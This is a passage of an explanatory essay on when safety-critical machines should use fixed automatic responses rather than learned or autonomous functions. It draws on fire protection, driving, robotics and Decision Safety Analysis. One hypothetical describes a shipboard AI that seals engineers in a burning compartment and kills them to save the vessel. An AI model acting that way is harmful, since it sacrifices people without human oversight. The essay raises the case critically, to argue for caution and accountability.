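# When to use a fixed automatic response instead of learned autonomy in safety-critical systems

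## Automation, autonomy and learned functions

Many machines act on the physical world without a person controlling them. A boiler lights when a room cools, a car brakes for a pedestrian, and an infusion pump stops when air enters the line. Designers decide in advance how each machine will respond, either by writing down the response to each condition or by training a function until its outputs are good enough. Where a wrong response can injure someone, this is a safety decision, and making it requires distinguishing automation, autonomy and learned functions, which even specialists confuse.

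Automation is a machine carrying out responses that people specified in advance. Autonomy is a system's capacity to choose its own actions, without human control, in situations its designers did not list individually. A learned function is a part of a system whose mapping from input to output came from training on data or from trial and error.

### From sensing to acting

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as a cycle of four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. In an aircraft, for example, a barometer senses air pressure. In the understanding step, software converts that pressure to an altitude, correcting for air temperature and for areas of high and low pressure. The system then decides whether to climb, and acts by moving the control surfaces. The aircraft rises, the pressure falls, and the next reading starts the cycle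 again.

Engineers can build the understanding and deciding steps from conventional components, learned ones or a mixture. They therefore usually choose between written and learned behaviour for each function rather than once for the whole machine. The steps also run concurrently and at different rates. In a small drone used as an example in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), object detection runs about 30 times a second, route planning about 10 times, and the controller that keeps the drone on its path about 200 times.

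Feedback makes the cycle a loop, and a thermostat is the simplest case. Suppose it switches the heating on at 19.5 degrees and off at 20.5. The heating warms the room, the sensor registers the change, and the new reading determines when the thermostat switches next. If somebody opens a window, the temperature drops sooner and the heating comes on sooner, although the designer wrote no rule about windows. A heater on a timer would run for the same hour regardless. Control that measures the effect of its own actions and corrects them is called closed-loop control. It lets one short rule handle many disturbances, but only those that reach the sensor, so a thermostat mounted above a radiator will leave the rest of the room cold.

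In fixed behaviour, designers specify in advance how a system responds to sensed conditions, and the system then runs on feedback without a person. Its motion may differ each time, but the rule that produces the motion does not change. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots for hazardous places, says that a thermostat reacts rather than decides. Factory welding robots are more elaborate but similar in kind. Gammelli and colleagues explain that nobody prescribes the robots' exact motor commands, because the precision of the weld demands feedback, but engineers arrange the workspace around the robot and prepare responses to the variations they expect.

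### Four ways to fight a fire on a ship

Spayne, Lacey and colleagues describe four grades of fire protection in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, a paper for a naval engineering conference in November 2024. In the manual grade, a person sees the fire, shouts, and fights it with a handheld extinguisher. In the automatic grade, a detector senses smoke and an alarm sounds.

The automated grade has several sensors and a Boolean table, which lists an output for each combination of true and false inputs. Heat alone triggers a warning to investigate, smoke alone sounds the alarm, and both together sound the alarm and start the spray. An engineer can read the whole table in a few seconds, dispute any row, and test every row before the ship sails.

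In the autonomous grade, an AI model trained on millions of human examples runs the ship's machinery. It uses data from sensors throughout the vessel, along with the crew's locations, the state of the fuel tanks, the ship's orders and the enemy's activity. A fire breaks out in a machinery space with engineers inside. Maintenance logs record a small leak at a nearby fuel valve, which the crew have been managing with rags and buckets. The model calculates that the engineers will probably neither put out the fire nor escape before it reaches the valve. It seals the compartment with them inside and releases a gas that drives out the oxygen, which kills the engineers but saves the ship. With slightly different inputs, the model might have done something completely different.

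The case is hypothetical, but it shows that a table of responses cannot cover every situation. No designer wrote a row for that combination of leak, people and moment in a battle. Spayne and colleagues add that somebody may have to justify the result in court, and that a human chief engineer might or might not have acted the same way.

Spayne and colleagues interviewed twenty people from the UK Ministry of Defence and industry, and most of them confused automated capabilities with autonomy. The sample is small and comes from one defence community, but the interviewees knew systems such as the Phalanx gun in detail. Spayne and colleagues partly blame published "autonomy scales", including one from the International Maritime Organization that mostly grades kinds of remote control. The interviewees also agreed that autonomy should be adjustable, like a volume control, so Spayne and colleagues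 treat it as a state that a system enters and leaves. They then ask whether a given capability needs autonomy at all.

### Two separate questions

Unlike the third fire system, the fourth learned its behaviour and chooses among actions that nobody listed. These two properties often occur together, so people treat them as one, but a system can have either without the other.

*INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) scores systems from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions, and it scores how far engineers specified a system's behaviour separately from how far the system depends on an operator. The "underspecification" dimension records how much of the behaviour people wrote down. At level 0 they encoded all of it as instructions or rules, and at level 1 typically more than two thirds. By level 3 the system has learned most of its behaviour, from labelled data or from closely supervised trial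 and error, and at level 5 people have supplied little beyond high-level objectives. Other dimensions cover operational independence, which is whether the system needs a human operator to intervene or keep watch.

Running without an operator is not enough to make a system autonomous as defined above, since a thermostat does that too. The useful questions for a designer are whether people specified the behaviour or a machine learned it, and whether the system picks from a list of responses or works out its own course of action.

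| | Responses listed in advance | Chooses its own course of action |
|---|---|---|
| **Specified by people** | A thermostat, or the Boolean fire table | A route planner built from written rules |
| **Learned** | An image classifier whose label triggers a fixed rule | A network that turns camera images directly into steering |

A robot with a planner can act autonomously without learning. For example, programmers might give a warehouse robot a map, a minimum distance to keep from people, and a procedure that searches for the shortest permitted route. If a pallet falls across an aisle, the robot can find a detour that no programmer drew. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* describes a related design, a software agent that selects at run time from "guarded actions", each with a condition that must hold before the agent can take it. Mathematical proof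 is more likely to work on such an agent than on a machine-learned system, so autonomy does not by itself make a system opaque.

The classifier is the reverse case, and the more dangerous one in safety work. Suppose a network labels medical scans as benign or malignant, and a written rule sends every patient with a malignant label to a specialist the same day. The system doesn't choose what to do, because each label has a fixed response. But the rule depends on the label, which may be wrong. If the network labels a cancer benign, the rule works as written and the patient goes home, and an engineer who inspected only the rule would find no fault.

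A single machine can combine automation, autonomy and learned functions. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes a firefighting drone that patrols a list of preset locations. When its cameras find a fire, it flies there and sprays it. If the battery falls to a critical threshold, it returns to its starting point or lands at once. The patrol and the battery response are fixed. Finding and approaching a fire requires more capable software, and how much of that is learned depends on how the developers built it.

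Porter and colleagues say designers may leave behaviour unspecified to save time and money, because several routes to the same objective are acceptable, or because it is difficult to write down what people do by tacit skill. The last seems the best reason. Most adults can recognise a pedestrian in the rain, but hardly anyone could state the rule in terms of pixels.

### Why a frozen network is still not fixed behaviour

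A neural network is a long formula containing many numbers called weights. During training, software repeatedly runs examples through the formula, measures the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Developers can then freeze the weights before the product goes into service. After that, the network does not change, and in ordinary conditions the same input gives the same output.

The Royal Academy of Engineering, in *The journey to an autonomous transport system*, describes existing transport automation, such as cruise control and automatic train doors, as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. A trained network whose weights no longer change can also be deterministic, so determinism cannot distinguish fixed automation from learned functions.

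A fixed table and a trained network differ in where their responses come from and whether anyone can read them. The network's developers chose the examples and the measure of error, and training produced the responses, so nobody wrote down what the network should do in each condition. McDermid and colleagues describe the objectives as "not directly defined". The result is also hard to read afterwards, because there can be too many possible inputs to list. A fire-response table with two on/off sensors has four rows, and one with ten has 1,024, which an engineer could still check. The number of possible 100-by-100-pixel images in 256 shades of grey has more than 24,000 digits.

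A simple rule can cover an endless range of inputs. A thermostat's rule, "at 19.5 degrees or below, switch on", covers every temperature up to that point. For a large network there is usually no such rule. Some learned relationships do reduce to clear rules, which engineers can analyse in the traditional way, and a learned rule that they have read and approved line by line is close to a specified one. Others, according to *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use*, are too complex for that. Correct behaviour on one image then gives limited assurance about very similar images. As an example of what to look for, the white paper gives a change of a few pixels that turns a red traffic light into a green one.

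Freezing a learned function before deployment keeps the version in use the same as the version that passed the tests, which may not be the case if the system goes on learning in service. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue that systems able to alter themselves in this way almost certainly cannot undergo the testing that weapons require. They warn against including such learning in the definition of autonomy, because the definition would then settle the safety argument in advance.

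### A word without an agreed meaning

A machine can be autonomous under one official definition and not under another. The US Department of Defense counts any weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Lundgren and Wood point out that this includes landmines. An earlier British military definition required a system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which excluded almost everything. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. This definition does not depend on how the equipment acquired its behaviour. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, as reproduced in bidt's *autonomous systems*, a system is autonomous only if it can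 modify its own intended domain of use or goal, which the warehouse robot cannot do.

Academic usage is also imprecise. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) reports Johnson and Verdicchio's distinction between automated artefacts, whose execution is entirely set in advance, and autonomous ones, whose course is set in real time from inputs. A car factory that adapts to a missing part is autonomous under this test, but so is a thermostat if the test is read literally.

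The Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group of the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, deliberately left "autonomous" undefined in its guidance. It worked from examples instead, assuming that people can generally tell whether a specific system is autonomous even if a general definition is hard to find. The interviews by Spayne and colleagues count against that assumption. Someone reading a contract or a standard is better off asking the two questions about each function than relying on the word "autonomous".

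### The vocabulary of safety

Safety engineers define the remaining terms more precisely. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as fuel dripping near hot machinery. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A system's operating domain is the set of places, conditions and situations in which it is meant to work and has been shown to be safe. McDermid and colleagues cite London's Docklands Light Railway as an established autonomous system with a good safety record. Its operating domain is narrow, with barriers to keep people off the track and signals to control the traffic. A care robot and a factory robot may be physically identical and still present different hazards, because their domains differ.

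Assurance is the process of establishing justified confidence that a system has a required property. Its main product is often a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. An integrity level specifies how much confidence is needed that a function will not fail, given the harm a failure could cause. Higher levels require more rigorous development and stronger evidence.

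ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") is the British test under which those responsible for a risk must keep reducing it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. A precaution that costs only a little more than its benefit is therefore still required. Abeywickrama and colleagues, reporting on a 2024 workshop with six UK regulatory and assurance bodies, list proof that designers considered several solutions, in line with ALARP, as part of the evidence for a safety case. Those solutions should include a fixed response wherever one could plausibly do the job of a learned function.

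## Why autonomy should be justified and not assumed

ALARP requires a design team to consider several solutions, but it doesn't settle which one the team should take when the evidence is thin. Some engineers and psychologists answer that the simpler one should win by default. Their argument has four steps:

1. A learned or autonomous function brings ways of failing that the system would not otherwise have.
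2. These failures are harder to find and to bound than the failures of specified behaviour.
3. Where a simpler means meets the same need, accepting the extra risk buys no safety.
4. So whoever proposes the function must show why the system needs it.

Steps 1 to 3 are factual claims, but step 4 is a rule about who has to justify the choice, so someone could accept the facts and still reject the rule.

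### New ways to fail

*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of US workshops, lists the risks that a learned function may learn unsafe behaviour and that training may produce something too complex to analyse. It adds that autonomous systems typically share decisions with a human operator, and that the coordination between the two can go wrong. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2023) cites an autopilot that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. People don't make that mistake, because they know that traffic lights do not hang in the sky. A railway signal that reaches the train by cable can't fail in this way, although the cable can break.

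An AI model adds new kinds of failure to the existing ones. Spayne and colleagues point out that the model runs within a system of ordinary hardware and software, all of which still needs the usual assurance.

But a new function often replaces something else, which removes some old failures. For example, replacing a human driver with a learned system removes the risk that the driver is drunk. The claim therefore holds for kinds of failure, but the total harm could go up or down.

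### Failures that are hard to find

*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* acknowledges that engineers sometimes choose learned techniques because these can find solutions that surprise people, and that this makes risk analysis difficult. Sifakis and Harel write that conventional risk analysis assumes engineers can work through the causes of danger at the design stage and build in a remedy for each. They consider this unrealistic for a machine in a complex environment. They also doubt that developers of autonomous systems will reach the confidence expected of aeroplanes, which they put at one failure in a billion flying hours.

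Sifakis and Harel are just as pessimistic about the traditional alternative, in which engineers model the system and its surroundings and derive the system's behaviour from the model. Autonomous driving is too complex for that method too, so they recommend a hybrid of the two. Specified behaviour is easier to check only where somebody can specify it, which is simple for a lift or a thermostat. A rule book meant to cover all city driving would also have gaps, and its writers could not list them.

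There is some evidence that engineers can reproduce robot failures in simple simulations. The white paper cites a study in which a crude simulation reproduced 32 of the 33 bugs that a robot's field tests had exposed. However, the researchers already knew which bugs they were looking for, and the difficulty with learned functions is the failures that nobody has seen yet.

### What counts as the same need

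If two devices meet the same need, it is hard to argue for the riskier one on safety grounds, so the disagreement is usually about what the need is.

In *To automate or not to automate*, Young and Stanton (2023) discuss adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car ahead. It was originally justified in part by the fact that more than a quarter of road collisions are rear-end collisions. Young and Stanton infer that drivers have difficulty judging their speed relative to the car in front, and ask whether this problem calls for automating speed control. Carmakers could instead make the rear of the car easier to perceive, building on the success of the high-mounted third brake light, or use the system's sensors to tell drivers the gap and the closing speed while leaving them in control.

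A better brake light is enough if the need is to help attentive drivers judge speed, but not if the need is to stop cars whose drivers have stopped paying attention, for example to look at a phone. Young and Stanton give no figures comparing the three options. A broad description of the need can make a simple device look inadequate, and a narrow one can make a complex device look pointless. A team should therefore write down the need, as a harm to prevent in stated conditions, before it compares solutions.

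A learned function may also be cheaper or faster without being any safer. The argument doesn't rule out using it for those reasons, but a company that does so can't present it as a safety measure.

### Who has to make the case

Whoever proposes autonomy should have to justify it, because they choose the design, hold the test data and usually profit from the sale, while the people exposed to the risk often have no say. When the evidence is unclear, a simple design is the better default because its mistakes are easier to find and correct. Sifakis and Harel appeal to the precautionary principle in European Union law. They want the law to require assurance that a computer's judgement is safe and fair wherever it takes part in critical decisions, and they warn against handing over such decisions for "doubtful performance benefits".

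The 2021 white paper, written by three academics and three staff members of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, includes a narrower rule that developers should use opaque statistical techniques, such as data-driven machine learning, only where necessary. They should avoid systems that continue learning after deployment "unless absolutely necessary". The reason is that ease of verification and understanding should be a key factor in choosing a component, much as it is in choosing a programming language for safety-critical software.

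This rule restricts opaque methods but not other kinds of autonomy. The white paper even prioritizes automating tasks that harm workers, including where automation costs more, because it concerns radioactive and toxic places where the alternative may be to send in a person. The white paper is not binding, and it does not define "necessary".

Spayne and colleagues propose a six-step process for assuring autonomous systems in the Royal Navy. In the fourth step, the project team answers a set of go/no-go questions, including whether the system needs autonomy, and in which parts, given the cost. According to their twenty interviews, some developers of autonomous ships and cars had assumed, without asking such questions, that their systems would never need manual control. They left out the controls and even the life support, and later had to retrofit them or abandon trials.

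Spayne and colleagues conclude that routinely buying autonomous systems is not currently viable. They would keep autonomy mainly for critical situations, such as when an operator is incapacitated. These are preliminary conclusions from doctoral research funded by the Royal Navy, and the interviews meant to validate the six-step process were still under way when the paper appeared. The emergency role also fits poorly with their proposal that a system should earn full accreditation through extensive safe operation, because a function that runs only in emergencies could take many years to build that record.

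They offer little support for their claim that an autonomous system is unlikely to reach production unless a critical safety function requires something that neither people nor automation could achieve. Their only source is a trade-press article, Airforce Technology (2022), about Project Mosquito, a British plan for an uncrewed aircraft to accompany crewed fighters. Spirit AeroSystems won a £30 million contract in early 2021 to develop a demonstrator and fly it by the end of 2023. In June 2022 the Royal Air Force announced that the project would not go beyond the design phase, after its analysis found that smaller and cheaper aircraft would probably give better value. The article doesn't discuss safety assurance or whether the aircraft needed autonomy, so Mosquito is not evidence that projects fail for lack of a real need, though perhaps some do.

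### Fixed automation has to answer too

The best-known critique of automation, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), predates modern machine learning and concerns fixed automation. It examines process plants in which automatic controllers handled normal operation and a human operator took over when something went wrong.

Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they think the operator is unreliable, yet they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent months watching a controller may have become a beginner again. The operator then has to take over when the plant is malfunctioning and needs more skill than usual. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people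 can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may therefore require the greatest spending on training.

Young and Stanton review the forty years of research since then and derive what they call the cliff-edge principle. Under this principle, designers should automate a task only when the technology can do all of it with perfect reliability, and should then hand over the whole task in one step. Until then, the person should stay in active control while the technology provides information and support. The principle is meant to avoid systems that work nearly all the time, because people come to rely on them and are unprepared when they fail.

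By this reasoning, a cruise control that follows a written rule is as suspect as a learned one if a driver has to supervise it. Fixed behaviour avoids this criticism only if nobody has to be ready to step in. Young and Stanton accept traction control and stability control, which perform a limited sub-task that needs either little conscious thought or a response beyond human ability. They also accept safety systems that stay in the background until something goes wrong. Bainbridge similarly argues that a plant should shut down automatically where this is simple and cheap. Where a failure can develop within seconds, as in a pressurised water reactor, Bainbridge considers a reliable automatic response essential whatever it costs. Many fixed responses that could replace a learned function are of this kind, including the smoke-and-heat table that starts a ship's fire spray.

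Taken literally, the cliff-edge principle would never allow a handover, because no real system is perfectly reliable. In 2023 Young and Stanton expected full automation of driving to take several decades, but robotaxi companies have already removed the driver in parts of some cities by restricting the operating domain, without making their cars perfectly reliable.

The principle also conflicts with the advice of others who are equally cautious about autonomy. The white paper describes advantages of delegating tasks to the machine in stages and recommends keeping remote control as a backup. The adjustable autonomy that Spayne and colleagues' interviewees favoured also needs a person ready to take over. Much of the disagreement may come from how long that person has to respond. Someone supervising a slow robot behind a shielding wall can realistically act as a backup, because they can stop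 the robot and spend several minutes working out what is wrong. A driver may have only a second or two, and so probably can't act as a backup for the car.

### The cost of waiting

More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016 with humans driving. A rule that requires justification for every new function but not for the existing system can keep a dangerous system in place.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organisation, estimated the cost of such a delay in a 2017 study called *The Enemy of Good*. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their scenarios:

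| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| **Cars go on sale** | 2020 | 2040 |
| **Safety at that point** | 10 per cent safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| **Later improvement** | About 90 per cent safer than today's drivers by 2035 | Little left to make |
| **Share of miles reaches 80 per cent** | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| **Lives saved by 2070** | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

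In this comparison, waiting for near-perfect cars leads to about 520,000 more deaths. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about autonomous and conventional cars. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in every scenario, and in the near term in most. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes the full report as finding the same long-term result when the stricter policy required cars to be only 75 per cent safer.

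Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, say automated driving could reduce injuries on US roads. They also caution that public crash data lack measures of exposure, such as miles driven.

Most of the benefit in the early scenario depends on the cars improving after they go on sale. If road deaths would otherwise stay at the 2016 level and autonomous cars covered 80 per cent of the miles, cars that remained 10 per cent safer than human drivers would save about 3,000 lives a year. Cars that were 90 per cent safer would save about 27,000. To achieve the larger saving, manufacturers have to collect data, retrain their software and release better versions.

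The early scenario also depends on being able to tell a car that is 10 per cent safer than a human driver from one that is 10 per cent more dangerous. RAND acknowledged in 2017 that no accepted method existed for this. A regulator who approved the more dangerous car by mistake would initially increase deaths. Young and Stanton question whether such models account for the harm caused when people supervise automation badly. Kalra warned that a public backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and thought the right threshold probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, an autonomous-vehicle company, and said he had no influence on the report.

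Kalra and Groves, however, were arguing against requiring autonomy to be perfect. Justifying autonomy only requires designers to explain why the system needs it. For city driving this is fairly easy, since nobody has managed to write down rules for recognising every pedestrian, and tens of thousands of deaths a year are reason enough to act. Their study provides this kind of justification by identifying a harm, a baseline and an estimated benefit.

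When a fixed response would be enough, the harm caused by delay can be a reason against using a learned function. If engineers could install a simple automatic shut-off this year, but a learned alternative would need three more years of development and testing, waiting for the alternative would expose people to injuries that the shut-off could have prevented.

### Lock-in and degrees of necessity

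Always trying the simplest option first can lead to a bad result even if each decision is sensible. Sifakis and Harel argue that the gap between driver-assistance systems and autonomous driving is too large to close through incremental improvement. A manufacturer that keeps adding fixed aids may end up with suppliers, trained staff and approvals that all depend on a design with limited potential. The driver is left with what Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Keeping a learned function out of service also prevents the manufacturer from gathering the operating experience that might have shown its value.

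Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, raise the possibility of accepting smaller risks in the short term for larger gains later. Topcu and colleagues warn that requiring too much assurance may keep the public safe today but stifle innovation and leave society exposed to future shocks, while requiring too little puts people at risk immediately.

A team can avoid some of this lock-in. The white paper suggests starting with a decision-support system, which gives advice but has no physical control, and using it as a prototype to check the decision process. This produces evidence without the risk that the software directly causes an accident, but it can't show what would have happened if someone had taken a different action. The team can also compare complete designs, not just individual functions, and set a date for reopening the decision.

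Another difficulty is that hardly any function is strictly necessary. With enough money, an operator could nearly always fence off the site, slow the machines down or hire more people. Spayne and colleagues use "necessary" in two senses. Their claim about production concerns functions that are impossible for people or automation, which is a very strict test. Their go/no-go questions consider cost, which makes necessity a matter of degree. The second sense is more useful, and a team can apply it by using the ALARP test to judge the risk that would remain with the simpler option.

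Suppose a driverless warehouse truck has a fixed rule to stop whenever somebody comes within five metres. A learned function that predicts where people will walk would let it stop much less often. If the extra stops injure nobody, the warehouse wants the learned function for productivity, not safety. If the stops are so frequent that workers start disabling the rule, there is a safety problem, but a lower speed with a shorter stopping distance, or a separate walkway, might solve it without the learned function.

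### Changing the baseline

Whether a learned function improves safety depends on what it is compared with. Suppose workers who control a process by hand suffer ten injuries a year, and that a fixed controller would reduce that to four and a learned controller to five. The learned controller would halve the number of injuries compared with manual control, but there would be one more a year than with the fixed controller and five more than if the process were not run at all. A salesman could therefore mislead a buyer by citing only the comparison with manual control, even though it is accurate.

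A comparison between an autonomous system and a person should include what people do well. RAND attributes more than 90 per cent of crashes to human error, but that figure doesn't count the crashes that drivers prevented by adapting to something unexpected. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises treating variation in human performance as a liability, and argues that training, procedures and automation would seldom work without that variation. The choice of driver also matters, because the average driver's record includes drunk and distracted driving. A car that is 10 per cent safer than average may still be more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver. Such cars could reduce total deaths while increasing the risk to some of the people who switch to them.

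A learned function usually has more difficulty improving on a baseline that includes fixed automation, because the fixed system has already removed the easier part of the risk. The proposer then has to show which dangerous situations the fixed response misses and how many of them the learned function would catch. Any new failures the learned function introduces count against that gain. The fixed system's designers also have to show that it works and that it doesn't depend on an operator staying alert through hours of uneventful monitoring.

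Designers can easily forget that not doing the task is an option. Bainbridge argued that nobody should build a plant that can fail within seconds if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Sometimes doing nothing is also dangerous. Radioactive waste in a corroding tank will not stay there safely forever, and sending people in to remove it exposes them to radiation. That exposure is a strong reason to use a robot, but it doesn't by itself justify an autonomous one, because a remote-controlled robot also keeps people away from the waste.

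## Finding the decisions that need autonomy

A team that wants an autonomous robot to clear a radioactive tank has to divide the task into separate decisions and choose between fixed and learned behaviour for each one. The robot has to choose a route, adjust its grip on objects of unknown shape, leave before its battery runs out, and stop if somebody opens the door. Adjusting the grip might justify a learned function, but a battery meter and a preset threshold are enough to decide when to leave.

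*Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) describes Decision Safety Analysis, a method developed at the University of York to find unsafe decisions in systems that were already going to be autonomous. Its main product is a table of what would happen if the machine took each of its options in each situation. A team can also use this table to separate the decisions that need autonomy from those that a fixed response could take over.

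### What counts as a decision

Osborne and colleagues separate deciding from understanding. Working out whether an object ahead is in a vehicle's path is understanding, and choosing what to do about it is deciding. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for medical devices, where classifying a patient's vital signs is understanding and choosing whether to increase the medication is deciding. Leaving the dose unchanged is also a decision, and it can harm the patient by delaying treatment.

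A system can only decide about things it controls, so it usually has few options. A vehicle controls its speed and direction. A driverless shuttle approaching a roundabout can stop and wait, or enter at a chosen speed. Many more conditions should determine that choice. A cyclist on the roundabout to the shuttle's right matters, and the weather and road surface may too, but a pedestrian on the footpath 20 metres behind the shuttle does not.

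A hazardous scenario combines what the system is doing, the relevant state of its surroundings and the decision it makes. Entering a roundabout is safe when the road is clear but dangerous when a cyclist is on it, so nobody can call a decision safe or unsafe without describing the situation.

The team finds the decisions by drawing a flow chart of the task. The chart shows where the system needs information, where it has to choose, and what the options are for each choice. It also records assumptions, such as that the battery holds enough charge for the trip.

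### The five steps

1. List the features of the surroundings that could affect the decision, using the description of the operating domain.
2. Identify each decision point and the options available there.
3. Combine every option with the real state of the surroundings and with the believed state, which is whatever the system's software currently registers and may be wrong.
4. Work out the outcome of each combination, and write down the dangerous ones as hazardous scenarios.
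5. Define mitigations. These can be design changes, such as adding a different type of sensor, or safety requirements on the sensing, on the decision-making or on supporting infrastructure.

The third step can produce a very long table. One yes-or-no feature, such as whether a corner is blind, has four combinations of real and believed state. With four options, that makes 16 rows. Each further feature multiplies the number of rows by four, so two features give 64 rows and five give 4,096. The first step therefore has to leave out any feature that could not affect the decision.

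The fifth step uses a well-established technique, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). Engineers take one design element at a time, apply guide words such as "more", "less" and "other than", and ask what each deviation would cause. For an object detector, Hawkins and colleagues interpret "less" as detecting fewer objects than are present, and "other than" as classifying an object as something it is not. In Decision Safety Analysis, engineers do this only for the points on the flow chart that could contribute to a dangerous outcome, because the fourth step has already set aside the safe combinations.

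### A delivery robot at a blind corner

Osborne and colleagues tried the method on small robots they were developing to carry packages around a three-storey university building. Someone calls a robot and loads a package, and the robot takes it to the recipient. A building management system controls the doors, lift and lighting, and a central server allocates the jobs, but each robot controls its own movement. Several situations on the journey require a decision, such as a forbidden zone on the route, a person in the way, or a corner that the robot's sensors cannot see around.

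In the blind-corner example, a static object also lies in the robot's path. The robot can continue at its current speed, continue more slowly, take another route, or stop and wait. The published extract lists 14 of the 16 combinations:

| Option | Hazard present and registered | Hazard present but not registered | No hazard, but robot registers one | No hazard, none registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
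| **Continue at current speed** | Collision | Hazardous | Safe, but only because of a planning bug | Correct |
| **Continue at reduced speed** | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Safe, but only because of a planning bug | Safe, but only because of a planning bug |
| **Take another route** | Correct | Safe, but based on a mistaken understanding | Safe, but only because of a planning bug | Not listed |
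| **Stop and wait** | Safe but inefficient | Safe but inefficient | Potentially unsafe because the stop is sudden | Not listed |

If a robot continues at its current speed towards a real hazard, the physical result is much the same whether or not its software has detected the hazard. A robot that detects the hazard and carries on has made a bad decision from good information, and a written rule to slow down or turn away would correct that. The same rule would not help a robot that has not detected the hazard, because nothing would trigger it. Hawkins and colleagues leave the robot's believed state out of the definition of a hazardous scenario because they treat it as only a possible cause, but that cause matters a great deal when choosing between fixed and learned behaviour.

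The table marks stopping as potentially unsafe when the robot stops suddenly for a hazard that isn't there, because a person walking close behind might trip over it. The shuttle has the same problem at the roundabout, where an unexpected stop for a non-existent cyclist could cause a rear-end collision. Both stops are false activations, protective responses triggered when there is no danger. (Osborne and colleagues call the underlying error a "false negative" at one point, but the usual term is a false positive.) In one of the two combinations the table doesn't list, the robot stops although there is no hazard and it has registered none, which would surprise the person behind just as much.

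A justified stop can be dangerous too. In a similar table for a robot that meets an object in its path, Hawkins and colleagues mark stopping as a possible obstruction hazard even when the object is real. A robot waiting in a narrow corridor could, for example, block people leaving during a fire. The 2022 table lists a comparable stop as "safe but inefficient". These entries are judgements, and careful analysts can disagree about them, so a team should record its reasons for each one.

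The example also treats the corner and the object as a single condition that is either present or absent, so it has no row for a robot that knows about the corner but not the box behind it. This seems the most likely way for the accident to happen. Giving the two features separate states would have covered this case, but the table would have needed 64 rows.

### What the analysis produced

Osborne and colleagues derived 32 safety requirements for the whole delivery system and allocated 29 to the robots and three to the building management system. To test the method's efficiency, they carried out a full HAZOP on every point in the flow charts. It took a long time and ran to 834 lines, but it produced no further requirements for the robots.

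This is good evidence that the shorter analysis lost little in this case, but weaker evidence that the 32 requirements are complete. The same researchers carried out both analyses using the same flow charts, so both would probably have missed any feature of the building that the charts left out. Osborne and colleagues acknowledge that a missing feature could hide a critical interaction.

They also applied the method to only one robot system, in a building where they could largely control the surroundings, and they do not claim that the result generalises. They planned further trials outdoors, with several robots and with robots that work alongside people. Control over the surroundings matters particularly for replacing autonomy, because a road has no management system that can open doors and slow down every vehicle.

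### What the building can take over

Six of the requirements appear with the blind-corner table. Five apply to the robot, which must take blind corners into account when it plans a route, be aware of those on its path, avoid false detections, slow to 0.25 metres per second as it approaches one, and give audio and visual alerts. The sixth requires the building management system to enforce lower speeds in areas with blind corners.

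Osborne and colleagues use the building's speed limit to protect people when a robot has not detected a real hazard and continues at its current speed. Walls rarely move, so somebody can mark the permanent corners on a plan once, and no robot has to recognise them afterwards. The system still has to locate each robot and be able to slow it down, but those are simpler problems than recognising a corner from camera images.

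A bag left against the side of a desk can also block the robot's usual line of sight and create a blind corner. The bag is not on the building's plan, so a speed limit based on the plan will not apply there, and the robot has to perceive the obstruction itself. Osborne and colleagues suggest using a depth camera to detect when the robot cannot see as far as usual in that direction, which also requires information about the building's layout.

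In this building, a fixed response can handle permanent blind corners, but temporary ones need perception. That perception does not have to be learned. If the map predicts eight metres of clear view and the camera measures three, a written rule can compare the numbers and slow the robot down. Engineers would need to test whether that works with real clutter. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* (Osborne and Hawkins), a follow-up on the York robots, describes laboratory tests with a cardboard box, an office chair with five castors and a transparent container. No single sensor detected all three in every lighting condition.

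The team could also remove the decision by making the robot travel at 0.25 metres per second everywhere, so that it never needs to identify corners and slow down for them. A 100-metre delivery would take 6 minutes and 40 seconds, which might be acceptable for a parcel but not for urgent medicine.

### Questions to ask of each decision

Decision Safety Analysis finds dangerous decisions, but it does not determine whether they need autonomy. Four further questions help with that. They are a synthesis of the research described here and do not come from a published standard:

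- Can the system measure the relevant state directly?
- Can designers list the right action for each state in advance?
- Can somebody change the surroundings so that the decision disappears?
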